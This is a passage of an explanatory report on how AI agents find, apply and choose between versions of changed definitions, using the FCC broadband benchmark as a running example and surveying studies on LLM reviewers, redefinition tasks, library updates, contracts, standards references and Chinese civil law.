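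In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether a second model reviewing the work would notice the gap. They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. The organization's index records which RFCs have replaced others. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones, which served as controls, to the question of which document specified a subject on a given date.

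RFC 2821, an email standard that RFC 5321 replaced in 2008, can illustrate three of the four. The dates in the questions are invented.

| Answer | Document cited | Date in the question | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated citation | RFC 2821 | 2020 | no |
| Current citation | RFC 5321 | 2020 | yes |
| Earlier date | RFC 2821 | 2005 | yes |
| Update only | RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated but did not replace | 2020 | yes |

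A reviewer that objected to every old document would catch the outdated citation but also reject the answer for 2005. One that objected to any document with a newer one on the same subject would reject RFC 6810.

The four reviewing models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but not the sentences that stated a replacement. An outdated citation counted as caught only if the model gave replacement as the reason. The table shows the results out of 48 when the models had these texts but no record of replacements.

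| Reviewing model | Outdated citations caught | Current citations rejected | Earlier dates rejected | Updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A rejection counts only if the model objected that a document had been replaced or was not yet published. These models were clearly comparing dates. In a pilot, another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the correct answers for earlier dates. Without those correct answers as a control, it would have looked nearly as good as the best models.

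With a correct record, each of the four models caught 47 or 48 of the outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The models still had the texts, and only the one line about a document's status changed. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught.

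| Reviewing model | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses under "in force", the model raised no objection. The result was similar when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, though 12 of the 24 were the same as before.

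The wording "No replacement recorded" was true but recovered few of the lost catches. Calling the line an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, worked much better for the three models other than Gemma, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With the warning, these three models also went back to rejecting six to eight of the 48 updated documents that were still in force. They seem to have relied on the texts again instead of weighing them against the record.

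Shah and colleagues do not know why the models deferred to the record. Trusting a lookup that appears official is reasonable when nothing suggests it has gaps. When the researchers let the models report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other models rarely or never did.

The county's agent should therefore treat its search as unfinished if the register shows no change since 2015. It should look for later FCC reports and tell any reviewer which sources it searched and that the register may have gaps. Even then, the reviewer may miss a replacement that looks different from the original. For the 15 pairs of RFCs with clearly different titles, the models caught between 2 and 13 of the outdated citations from the texts alone. The study used whole documents and short abstracts, so it did not test a threshold that changes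 in one paragraph of a long report.

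## Whether a model follows a new definition once it has it

Suppose the search succeeds, and the FCC's 100/20 benchmark is now in the prompt of the county's agent. The prompt then conflicts with what the model learned in training, from years of text that used 25/3 as the benchmark for "broadband". Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. The total for Mill Lane depends on how the agent resolves it.

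| What the agent does with the new definition | How it sorts the four addresses | Homes with broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | still uses 25/3 | 3 |
| Adopts it in name but misapplies it | requires 100 Mbps for downloads and forgets the 20 Mbps for uploads | 2 |
| Applies it correctly | requires both 100 and 20 | 1 |

A principal would find it hardest to notice a misapplied definition, because the agent can quote the right benchmark directly above the wrong total.

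### Redefining π

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winner, *Redefine*, has 1,244 short items. In a typical item, the model must "Redefine π as 462" and then give the first digit of π. It chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one.

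In every family of models, the largest did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest scored at or below it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They warn that such a model might keep giving outdated answers even after a search has found the new information, which is the risk for the county's agent.

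*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar problem in programming. The prompt swapped the standard Python functions `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. After the swap, the correct way to display the length of `x` was `len(print(x))`, but the models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

Most models in the contest had not been trained to follow instructions. The test also compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, so the models had no chance to reason first. Training them to follow instructions might not have helped, though. In another prize-winning task, models had to copy sentences that contained small mistakes, and performance declined more steeply with size in two model families that had received such training.

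Wu and Xiao gave the same 1,244 Redefine items to three recent models. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. Without the redefinitions, both GPT models gave the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so the new definitions were changing their answers.

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, so even a new model can do poorly on this test. But it did much better with definitions that people actually use. It correctly answered 93.2 per cent of questions about the jargon of Reddit communities when given the community's own glossary entry, and 94.0 per cent of questions about a cryptocurrency exchange when given the entry from the exchange's documentation. The models that wrote those questions had seen the entries, which may have made the questions easier. The definitions may also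 have been easier to follow because they were more plausible. Online communities often give common words special meanings, but people don't seriously redefine π as 462. The FCC's benchmark is more like the community jargon in this respect.

Strong models have also failed on simple redefinitions in logic. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Seven of these redefined an operator or a circuit component. Claude and ChatGPT each got six of the seven right, and Gemini got five.

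One question concerned the expression AB, which normally means "A and B". The prompt redefined it as A + B, meaning "A or B", and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition,

AB + A′B = (A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1,

because either A or its opposite is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

In another question, the prompt described a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate works. Claude rejected the description and used the standard NAND gate, and the researchers count this as an error. It would be an error in an exam that had redefined the gate on purpose, but an engineer who had confused the two gates would want the correction. The test had only seven such questions, so it shows that these failures occur but not how often.

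### When later text uses the word differently

An agent usually gets a definition along with other text. The county's agent might read the 100/20 benchmark and then a 2019 planning report that describes 2 Mill Lane, with its 50/10 connection, as having broadband. The report never mentions the benchmark, but that connection counts as broadband only under the old one.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied a simplified version of this situation with one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They paired each of 30 common words with every other in both directions, for a total of 870 pairs. For each pair, they told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, then measured how likely the model was to fill a blank with each word.

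In the paper's example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the sentence to complete is "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". The model did adopt the new vocabulary. Without the instruction, the average probability was 18 per cent for the natural word ("mouse" in the example) and close to zero for the other word ("letter"). With the instruction, the natural word fell to 2 per cent and the other word rose to 59 per cent.

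The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the blank. The table shows the effect of each combination. The blank is about a cat's prey in the first two rows and about something a woman puts in the post in the last two.

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | almost none |
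| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | reversed: "mouse" becomes the likelier word again |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | reversed: "letter" becomes the likelier word again |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | weakened, but not reversed |

The sentence in the first row, which uses "letter" as the instruction requires, made almost no difference in the main experiment. In a smaller test with 56 pairs, where the instruction applied "for the rest of this conversation", the sentence raised the probability of the redefined word by about 15 percentage points.

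The reversals are more striking because the same sentences had little effect without a redefinition. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, and this could explain part of the result, since the word that becomes more likely in each reversal appears in the inserted sentence. But repetition can't explain the last row, where "mouse" appears in the sentence and becomes less likely.

Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge a weakness in the test. The instruction is about how to interpret a word, while the blank measures which word the model produces. Someone told to read "letter" as "mouse" could still reasonably write "mouse". The sentence in the second row doesn't contradict the instruction, because two words can share a meaning. The reversal there may only show that the model sensibly chose the ordinary word.

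The study also used a single, fairly small model that had no chance to reason before answering, so it can't show how often a current agent would return to 25/3 after reading an old report. Its results are still a reason to keep the definition near the work it applies to and to label older documents with the benchmark they use.

### Python functions that changed after training

A programmer can often detect a misapplied definition by running the code. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023: 45 functions that the developers had removed or advised against using, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They asked eleven models, all trained on data from before these releases, to write a short working example for each change.

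Some prompts contained only a brief notice of the change, and others added the function's documentation. The researchers had a model judge whether each example had *adopted* the change at least in part. They then ran the examples that passed this check, using the relevant library version. In a further test, they asked the models to reason step by step and check their own code against the documentation.

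| Material in the prompt | Adopted the change | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all 2,970 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief notice | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| Notice, documentation, reasoning and self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

The 42.6 and 66.4 per cent figures leave out examples that ignored the change, while the last column includes them. With a brief notice, only about a third of all examples both adopted the change and ran. Documentation gave the largest improvement, as it did in *LibEvoBench*.

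Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-checking raised the share of examples that ran by 11.33 per cent in relative terms. The gain is about 7.5 percentage points, of which the self-check contributed about 6. In the self-check, the model was told to confirm that the old function was gone, that the new one had all its required parameters, and that the code contained no invented ones. Unlike a model asked to define a term from memory, this model had the documentation to check against.

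With the full set of instructions, the model still failed to adopt the change in 195 examples. It left the change out altogether in 42 per cent of these, used only the old function in 16 per cent, and mixed the old and new functions in 12 per cent. In one example, GPT-4o mini was given the documentation for a new function, `numpy.unique_values`, but called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

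In a further 781 examples, the model adopted the change but its code didn't run. Just over half of these failures came from misusing the new function. Most often the model gave it the wrong parameters (27 per cent of the 781) or made wrong assumptions about how it would behave (16 per cent). The other 48 per cent were ordinary programming mistakes, such as syntax errors. A model sorted the failures into these classes, and when the researchers checked 50 by hand, 45 were sorted correctly.

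The models had the most trouble with modified functions. Even with documentation, they adopted only 87.1 per cent of these changes, and 58.2 per cent of the resulting examples ran. When they failed to adopt a modification, they most often used the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. This resembles the problem with "broadband", where the name is the same and only a detail has changed.

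Documentation did not help every model with modified functions. Among the examples that adopted the change, the share that ran fell with documentation from 77.7 to 70.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 41.9 to 14.3 per cent for CodeLlama-13B. With the self-check, CodeLlama-13B's share was 64.2 per cent. Larger models generally adopted more changes, but their code wasn't consistently more likely to run.

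All eleven models are well behind today's leading ones, so these percentages probably understate what a current coding agent can do. However, code that runs may still be wrong. If a function keeps its name and parameters but returns something different, a program that expects the old result may run without an error.

### Filling in a missing part from memory

A model can also misapply a definition that leaves something out. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, altered standard definitions and asked models whether the altered versions were correct. For example, the original definition of "conversational" describes a system in which "the interaction between the user and the system" resembles human dialogue. The altered version omits the user and the system.

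Every model accepted 69 of the altered definitions, and 62 of these had structural changes such as this omission. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one of the other models rejected. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models know enough to complete the definition themselves and so overlook the gap. The 78 cases are weak evidence for this, because a model that rejects many definitions will catch some errors by luck. But the explanation is plausible, and an agent working from a summary could overlook a gap in the same way.

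For example, the FCC's definition gives both download and upload speeds, but a news article might give only the new download speed. If the county's agent had only that article, the model might fill in the old upload speed of 3 Mbps from its training. It would then apply 100/3, a definition the FCC never adopted.

### Source definitions in real contracts

Contracts are a good test because they often give ordinary words a narrow meaning in one clause and rely on it in others. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra whether the distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that was not on the list. The model answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it, though a source definition may not always be enough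 to settle a question.

They repeated this with 1,500 questions from 215 commercial contracts. Adding the source definition raised accuracy from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. It corrected only 163 of the 320 errors and turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers had a model label the 157 uncorrected errors to look for reasons.

| Label | Errors |
|---|---|
| The usual meaning prevailed | 53 |
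| Faulty question | 39 |
| Missing relation, perhaps to another term or clause | 35 |
| Insufficient definition | 15 |
| Other or no label | 15 |

If the labels are right, the model fell back on the usual meaning in only about a third of these cases. But nobody has verified the labels, and Wu and Xiao warn that they may not describe the actual causes.

Faulty questions may explain some of the errors. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the source, and both supported the stored answer for only 13. One question depended on an exhibit redacted from the published contract. In another, the stored answer listed user guides among the rights that a contract had not granted, although the contract expressly granted them.

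The result was very different for another set of 671 contract questions, which were built around the definitions themselves. The source definition raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent, while a short explanation that a model had drafted from the source raised it only to 90.3 per cent. So the legal wording itself is not too difficult. The 1,500 questions started from a passage that used the term, and answering them could require the model to combine the definition with that passage or other parts of the contract.

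The two sets also differ in difficulty. For the larger one, the researchers sorted 6,529 questions into five levels of expected difficulty and took 300 from each. The hardest level contained only 505 questions, so hard questions are overrepresented, and the model would probably score higher than 84.0 per cent on the full collection.

The 83 answers that became wrong show that a definition can also do harm. In a separate test on Reddit questions, the researchers added selected glossary definitions to the passages a search had retrieved. For terms in the glossary, this corrected 92 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. For ordinary words outside the glossary, it corrected 14 and made 19 wrong, a difference that could be chance. An agent therefore gains little from adding definitions that a question doesn't need.

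Researchers have also tried to make models rely more on the prompt. *Context-aware decoding* compares a model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, then favours the words that the text made more likely. Wu and Xiao tried it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,200 contract questions. When the model had only the retrieved passages, the technique lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.9 per cent. It couldn't supply definitions that those passages lacked. Adding definitions raised accuracy to about 82 per cent with or without the technique, though this gain may be overstated because Wu and Xiao used the answer keys to choose which definitions to add.

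### Why some results are nearly perfect and others poor

Part of the difference comes from the models being newer. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, the largest models often scored at or below chance on Redefine, while GPT-6-astra gets nearly every item right. The items have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training, but DeepSeek still scores low even though its developers had the same access to them.

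GPT-5.6-terra followed 95.0 per cent of the redefinitions but answered only 84.0 per cent of the 1,500 contract questions correctly with the definition. Both results come from the same model, so its age can't explain the gap. Faulty and unusually hard questions account for some of it. The tasks also require different things. If π is 462, the model can read the first digit straight from the definition, but the definition of "Trademarks" doesn't mention reporting, so the model has to work out how the narrower meaning affects the distributor's duty.

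The Python results are similar. With documentation, models adopted the change 92.9 per cent of the time, often by copying a function's name from the prompt. They did much worse at producing code that ran, which required choosing suitable parameters and handling the result. Finding the right definition and stating it correctly are therefore poor evidence that an agent has applied it.

Long tasks add further difficulties. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 sets of material containing information that models were very unlikely to know, such as the laws of a fictional country or altered scientific definitions, and 1,899 tasks based on it. The material averaged about 10,400 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and ran to as many as 65,000. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten models, since replaced by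 newer ones, solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

Dou and colleagues found that models often failed because they ignored the material. The information they needed was usually available. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined 17,502 requirements from the benchmark and traced 71.6 per cent to explicit statements in the task or its material. Only 0.4 per cent could not be derived from either. The same study tested twelve existing methods for helping models use such material, and they did little better than putting all of it in the prompt.

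A low score on a long task doesn't mean that a model gets most of the details wrong, however. The tasks in *CL-bench* had an average of about 17 points to check. If a model got each point right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 17 right would be

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 per cent. An agent that applies a definition reliably to one address may likewise make several mistakes in a table of thousands.

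None of these studies varied only the length of the task. The long tasks also required models to work out more consequences, so the results can't show how much each factor matters. The county could test its own agent by giving it the 100/20 definition and a short list of addresses with known answers. A useful list would include an address like 3 Mill Lane, which fails only on upload speed, because an agent that ignored the definition or applied only part of it would count that address.

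## Which version of a definition applies

The county's agent may now have both broadband benchmarks, 25/3 and 100/20, in its prompt and be able to apply either one correctly, but it still has to choose between them. Always using the latest would give the wrong count for the county's 2016 to 2022 table, which needs 25/3. Lawyers face the same problem. Many of the Munich questions about German statutes required a version of the law that the legislature had since replaced.

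Standards bodies, regulators and courts often use terms that other documents define, so each has had to make its own rules about which version of a definition applies. Because these rules differ, an agent needs to know which one governs the text it is reading.

### Dated and undated references

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards that often cite one another. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, their rules for drafting standards, allows two kinds of citation. A *dated reference* includes the year of the edition, and an *undated reference* leaves it out.

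If a reference to a standard is dated, meaning that it gives the year, no later amendment to that standard applies, according to *What is a dated reference and an undated reference?*, an explanation from PKN, the Polish standards body. The entry *undated reference* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines an undated reference as one under which later revisions apply without any change to the regulation that cites the standard.

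Suppose the county signed two grant agreements in 2020 to connect homes that lack broadband, both following this convention. One defines broadband "as in the FCC's 2015 report" and the other "as the FCC defines it". Both definitions meant 25/3 when the agreements were signed. The first still does, but the second has meant 100/20 since March 2024. The house at 2 Mill Lane, with its 50/10 connection, now qualifies for help under the second agreement but not the first.

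PKN adds that writers use dated references particularly when they cite a specific chapter, table or drawing. This is probably because a new edition may renumber or remove the cited part. For example, slides on the Directives by JISC/JSA (2026), two Japanese standards organisations, refer readers to "Part 2:2021, 3.1.1" for the meaning of "document". Without the year, a reader could look up 3.1.1 in a later edition and find a different term.

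Other organisations use the same rule under other names. In oneM2M's *Normative references*, part of a telecommunications specification, a reference is "specific" if it gives a date, edition or version number, and then only the cited version applies. For a "non-specific" reference, the latest version applies, including any amendments.

However, a year beside a title doesn't always fix the edition, because the paragraph introducing the list of references may allow a different one. DICOM's *Normative References*, from a standard for medical images, lists the editions that were valid at publication, then encourages the parties to an agreement to consider using the most recent ones. An agent that applied the ISO convention here would treat the listed editions as compulsory, although the standard leaves the choice to its users.

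US federal regulations are stricter than any of these. An agency can make a private standard legally binding by citing it instead of copying it, a practice called *incorporation by reference*. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the citation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. If the standards body publishes a revision, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation.

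The restriction keeps control of the law with the agency. If a regulation followed each new edition automatically, a private committee could change a company's legal duties without the public notice that agencies normally have to give. But the restriction also means a regulation can go on requiring an edition that engineers stopped using years ago. An agent that checks a product against such a regulation needs the old edition, even if the standards body's website offers only the new one.

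### Judging events by the law of their time

Courts usually judge an event by the law in force when it happened, rather than when they decide the case, because people can only follow rules that already exist. This principle is called *non-retroactivity*.

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the changes. The old Succession Law let the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place. The Code extends this to the children of a dead brother or sister.

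Suppose a woman died in 2019 without a will, and her only close relatives were a brother and the daughter of a sister who had died earlier. The brother would inherit everything under the old law, but the niece would receive her mother's share under the Code. A court hearing the dispute in 2023 would ordinarily apply the old law, because the death came before the Code.

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has issued rules on when the Code applies to earlier events. Huang and colleagues summarise several of them:

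| Situation | Law that applies |
|---|---|
| The facts came before 2021 and no exception applies | Earlier law |
| The facts came before 2021, but the Code better protects people's lawful rights | Civil Code |
| The earlier law had no provision on the matter and the Code adds one | Civil Code |
| The parties made a contract before 2021 and the dispute concerns performance after the Code took effect | Civil Code |

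A court may also decide a case under the earlier law but use the Code's more detailed provisions to help explain its reasoning. A judgment may therefore mention the Code even though the court did not apply it.

Applying some of these rules takes legal judgment as well as knowing the dates. The Code is better for the niece but worse for the brother, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether it "better protects" the people in the dispute.

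### A treaty word that changed its meaning

In 1858 Costa Rica and Nicaragua agreed by treaty that Nicaragua owned the San Juan River and that Costa Rica had a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio" (for purposes of commerce). Costa Ricans later began to carry tourists on the river. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant trade in goods, so the treaty gave them no right to carry tourists.

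The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in its 2009 judgment in Costa Rica v. Nicaragua. It gave "comercio" its present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for payment. The Court reasoned that in 1858 the two countries had chosen a general word whose meaning was likely to change and had put it in a treaty with no end date, so they must be presumed to have intended its meaning to change over time.

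The FCC's benchmark fits this reasoning. Congress required reports every year, with no end date, and used the general word "advanced" without giving a speed. Freezing the word at its first meaning would defeat the purpose of the reports. BEAD's thresholds, by contrast, are numbers, so "25/3" does not come to mean 100/20 as technology advances.

A fixed meaning is easiest to justify when people have relied on it. If a company priced a contract under one definition, a committee's later revision should not change the work the company must do. Figures from different years are also comparable only if they measure the same thing. An evolving meaning suits a rule that has to work for decades without constant amendment. It also means that when a later edition corrects a mistake in the definition, the correction applies to the rule.

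### An order for choosing

The following procedure for an agent combines these rules. No institution has adopted it in this form.

1. **Use the edition that the task names.** This includes an edition named in the contract, regulation or standard that governs the task. Check how that document treats references, since the year may fix the edition (as in an ISO standard) or only record what was valid at the time (as in DICOM).
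2. **If no edition is named, use the task's as-of date.** Find the date of the facts or events, then the definition in force on that date. Check for transition rules that change the result.
3. **If the task has neither, use the definition now in force.** State the definition and its date, so that the principal can object.

A named edition comes first because somebody has already chosen it. The as-of date comes next, although the agent may have to infer it. The present definition comes last because the only reason to use it is an assumption that the principal is asking about the present. An undated reference belongs in the second or third step because it means the latest version, which for a report about 2022 could be the latest version in 2022.

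Applied to Mill Lane, with the same four connections throughout, the procedure gives these results:

| Task | What decides | Benchmark | Homes with broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on coverage in December 2022 | as-of date | 25/3 | 3 |
| Report on coverage in October 2026 | as-of date | 100/20 | 1 |
| Report on coverage in October 2026, "using the FCC's 2015 benchmark" | named edition | 25/3 | 3 |
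| "How many homes have broadband?" | definition now in force | 100/20 | 1 |

The third row is the only one where "use the latest" gives the wrong definition for a report about the present. A county might well want that figure to compare with its older tables.

### Where the order fails

During a transition, the newest edition may not apply yet. ISO (2026) told its committees on 1 May that a single new edition of Part 1 of the Directives, which sets out their procedures, would appear on 1 July and enter into force on 5 October. On that schedule, the new edition was not in force for its first 96 days, so an agent that looked for "the latest edition" in August would have found rules that no committee had to follow yet. Two versions can also apply on the same date, as they do while the FDA allows both sets of criteria for "healthy" foods.

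The facts of a case can also fall on both sides of a change. If two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019 and one of them delivered faulty goods in 2022, the agent has to decide which event the dispute is about before it can choose a version. Under the Supreme People's Court's rule on performance, the Code applies to a dispute about the 2022 delivery. The earlier law could still apply to a different question about the same contract, such as whether the 2019 signature was valid.

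An agent comparing figures over time should use one version of the definition for every date, even if the definition changed in between, and state which version it used. The FCC's August 2026 report used the 100/20 benchmark to compare access in June 2025 with access two years earlier, when the benchmark was still 25/3. If it had used the benchmark in force at each date, access might have appeared to fall when it had risen.

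Finally, the documents may cite different editions. The body of a contract might cite the FCC's 2015 report while an annex cites the 2024 one. Both are named editions, so the first step gives two answers. Many contracts include a clause on which part prevails, and the agent should look for one. If there is none, the agent shouldn't assume the newer citation is right. Somebody may have updated the annex and forgotten the body, or pasted the annex from another project.

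Software handles this kind of conflict better than legal documents do. If one library needs an old version of a component and another needs a new one, the installer reports the conflict and stops. But an agent that reads two conflicting citations can silently pick one. It should instead report the conflict to its principal, and include both results if producing them takes little work. On Mill Lane, it could say in one sentence that the count is three homes under the 2015 benchmark and one under the 2024 benchmark.

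### How models choose between old and new law

Huang and colleagues tested whether models choose the right version of the law in real disputes. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts applied the Civil Code in half of them and earlier statutes in the other half. The researchers gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions should apply. They then compared the model's answer with the provisions the court had cited.

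The score for a case is

correct provisions in the correct version / all provisions chosen by the court or the model.

Suppose a court applied the old versions of provisions A and B. A model answers with the old version of A, the new version of B, and an irrelevant provision C. It has one correct answer among three provisions, so it scores 1/3. An average score of 24 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model was right in 24 per cent of cases.

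The researchers tested nine models in their reasoning modes or at high reasoning effort, on four samples of 100 cases of each kind. All nine scored above 70 per cent where the Code applied and below 25 per cent where earlier law did. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap, with 70.1 and 23.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3 and 13.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.0 and 1.4 per cent. Applying the Code to a case under earlier law accounted for 69 to 94 per cent of each model's errors, after weighting for the number of laws in each case. The opposite mistake accounted for no more than 14 per cent.

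The problem was visible because the test had equal numbers of old and new cases. If most cases had come from recent events, the scores would have been high and the problem would have been missed.

### Knowing the law and choosing the wrong version

To check whether ignorance of the old law was the explanation, the researchers gave the models two short tests. In the first, the models had to decide whether each of 50 provisions came from the Code or from the statute before it, and they scored 88 to 100 per cent. In the second, they had to decide which law applied in 16 situations described in general terms, such as a dispute over events before the Code where no exception applies. All nine models scored above 80 per cent.

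These tests are much easier than the cases. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and recognising an old provision on the page takes less knowledge than recalling it. Even so, the models usually answered that old law applies to old facts when asked directly, but seldom applied this rule in the cases.

The effect of a reminder supports this reading. A *weak hint* was a reminder to consider the timing of events, the period in which a law has effect, and retroactivity, without specifying which law to prefer. A *strong hint* added the principle of non-retroactivity and its main exceptions. The table shows scores on old-law cases for models at medium reasoning effort.

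| Model | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 10.2% | 14.3% |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, nearly all the improvement came from the general reminder. Explaining the rules added almost nothing, as expected if the models had already learned them. Claude also improved but stayed far behind, and its results with the strong hint varied widely between samples (standard error of about 8 points).

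The wording of the default question may explain part of the gap. The question was which provisions should apply "if you encounter the following legal case", and it gave no hearing date and didn't mention old law. A model could reasonably have read it as being about current law. If so, the hints clarified the question as well as prompting the model to check. But a principal instructing an agent is likely to be just as vague, so the low scores without a hint are still relevant.

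A more serious limitation is that Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. Their results can't rule out that the hints simply pushed models towards old law, which would raise scores on these cases but lower them on new-law cases.

### More reasoning without a reminder

Giving the models more time to reason helped much less than the hints. GPT-5.4 rose from 2.1 per cent without reasoning to 23.7 per cent at high effort. Gemini stayed between 13.1 and 14.6 per cent at every level, and Claude between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. For two of the smaller Qwen models, the reasoning version did worse than the ordinary one. Qwen3-30B scored 2.0 per cent with reasoning and 29.2 per cent without it, which was the best result among the nine models when no hint was given.

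That best result may not show much understanding, because a model that often names older statutes out of habit would score well on old-law cases alone. Qwen3-30B's score without reasoning fell to 16.4 per cent with the strong hint, and the researchers don't report how it did on new-law cases in that mode.

Reasoning became useful once the model had a hint about what to reason about. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B rose from 2.8 to 51.2 per cent with the strong hint, while the ordinary version stayed below 10 per cent throughout. Huang and colleagues also report that, without a hint, scores on general reasoning tests were nearly unrelated to old-law scores (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19), but with a hint the two were clearly related (0.46 to 0.76). The 0.76 figure comes from five models, each tested with reasoning on and off, so it largely repeats the finding that reasoning helps after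 a hint.

The researchers also measured how sure four of the models were when their reasoning mentioned a statute or the period in which it applied. The hints made all four more accurate and less certain at those points. This agrees with earlier evidence that a model can apply an outdated sense of a word without much doubt. Here the models quickly settled on the newer version instead, unless the prompt gave them a reason to consider another.

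Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. The researchers tested several current ones without hints, and the table shows a selection.

| Model and reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 41.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 32.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 2.9% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 36.0% | 61.4% |
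| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 31.4% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 32.3% | 71.7% |

Reasoning made a larger difference for the GPT-5.6 models, but their scores on new-law cases fell as their scores on old-law cases rose. Luna gained 33 points on old-law cases and lost 19 on new-law cases. Part of the improvement therefore came from applying old law more often, rather than from telling the cases apart better. For the same reason, it would be useful to have new-law results for the hints.

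The bias towards the Code is hard to explain if a model gives whichever version its training data discusses most. Chinese courts applied the old Contract Law for more than 20 years, and the Code has been in force for less than six. Unless the Code has produced an exceptional amount of text, the volume of old judgments should have favoured the old law. Guan and colleagues found a similar preference in medical guidelines, and the other possible causes of that preference, such as training that rewards up-to-date answers, seem more likely here. Huang and colleagues did not examine the training data, so the cause remains unknown.

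TALD-Bench covers one reform in one country, and its labels are correct only if the courts cited the right law. It also gives the model no documents. An agent with a date filter could retrieve the law in force on a given day, but it would still have to decide which day matters, and the benchmark tests that decision.

### Projects that stay on an older release

In software, an older version often applies because a project's developers have *pinned* it, meaning they have specified an exact release. A Python project that lists `requests==2.31.0` will keep using that release of the Requests library, much as a dated reference to a standard means one particular edition. If the project lists only `requests`, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible release, as an undated reference would mean the latest edition.

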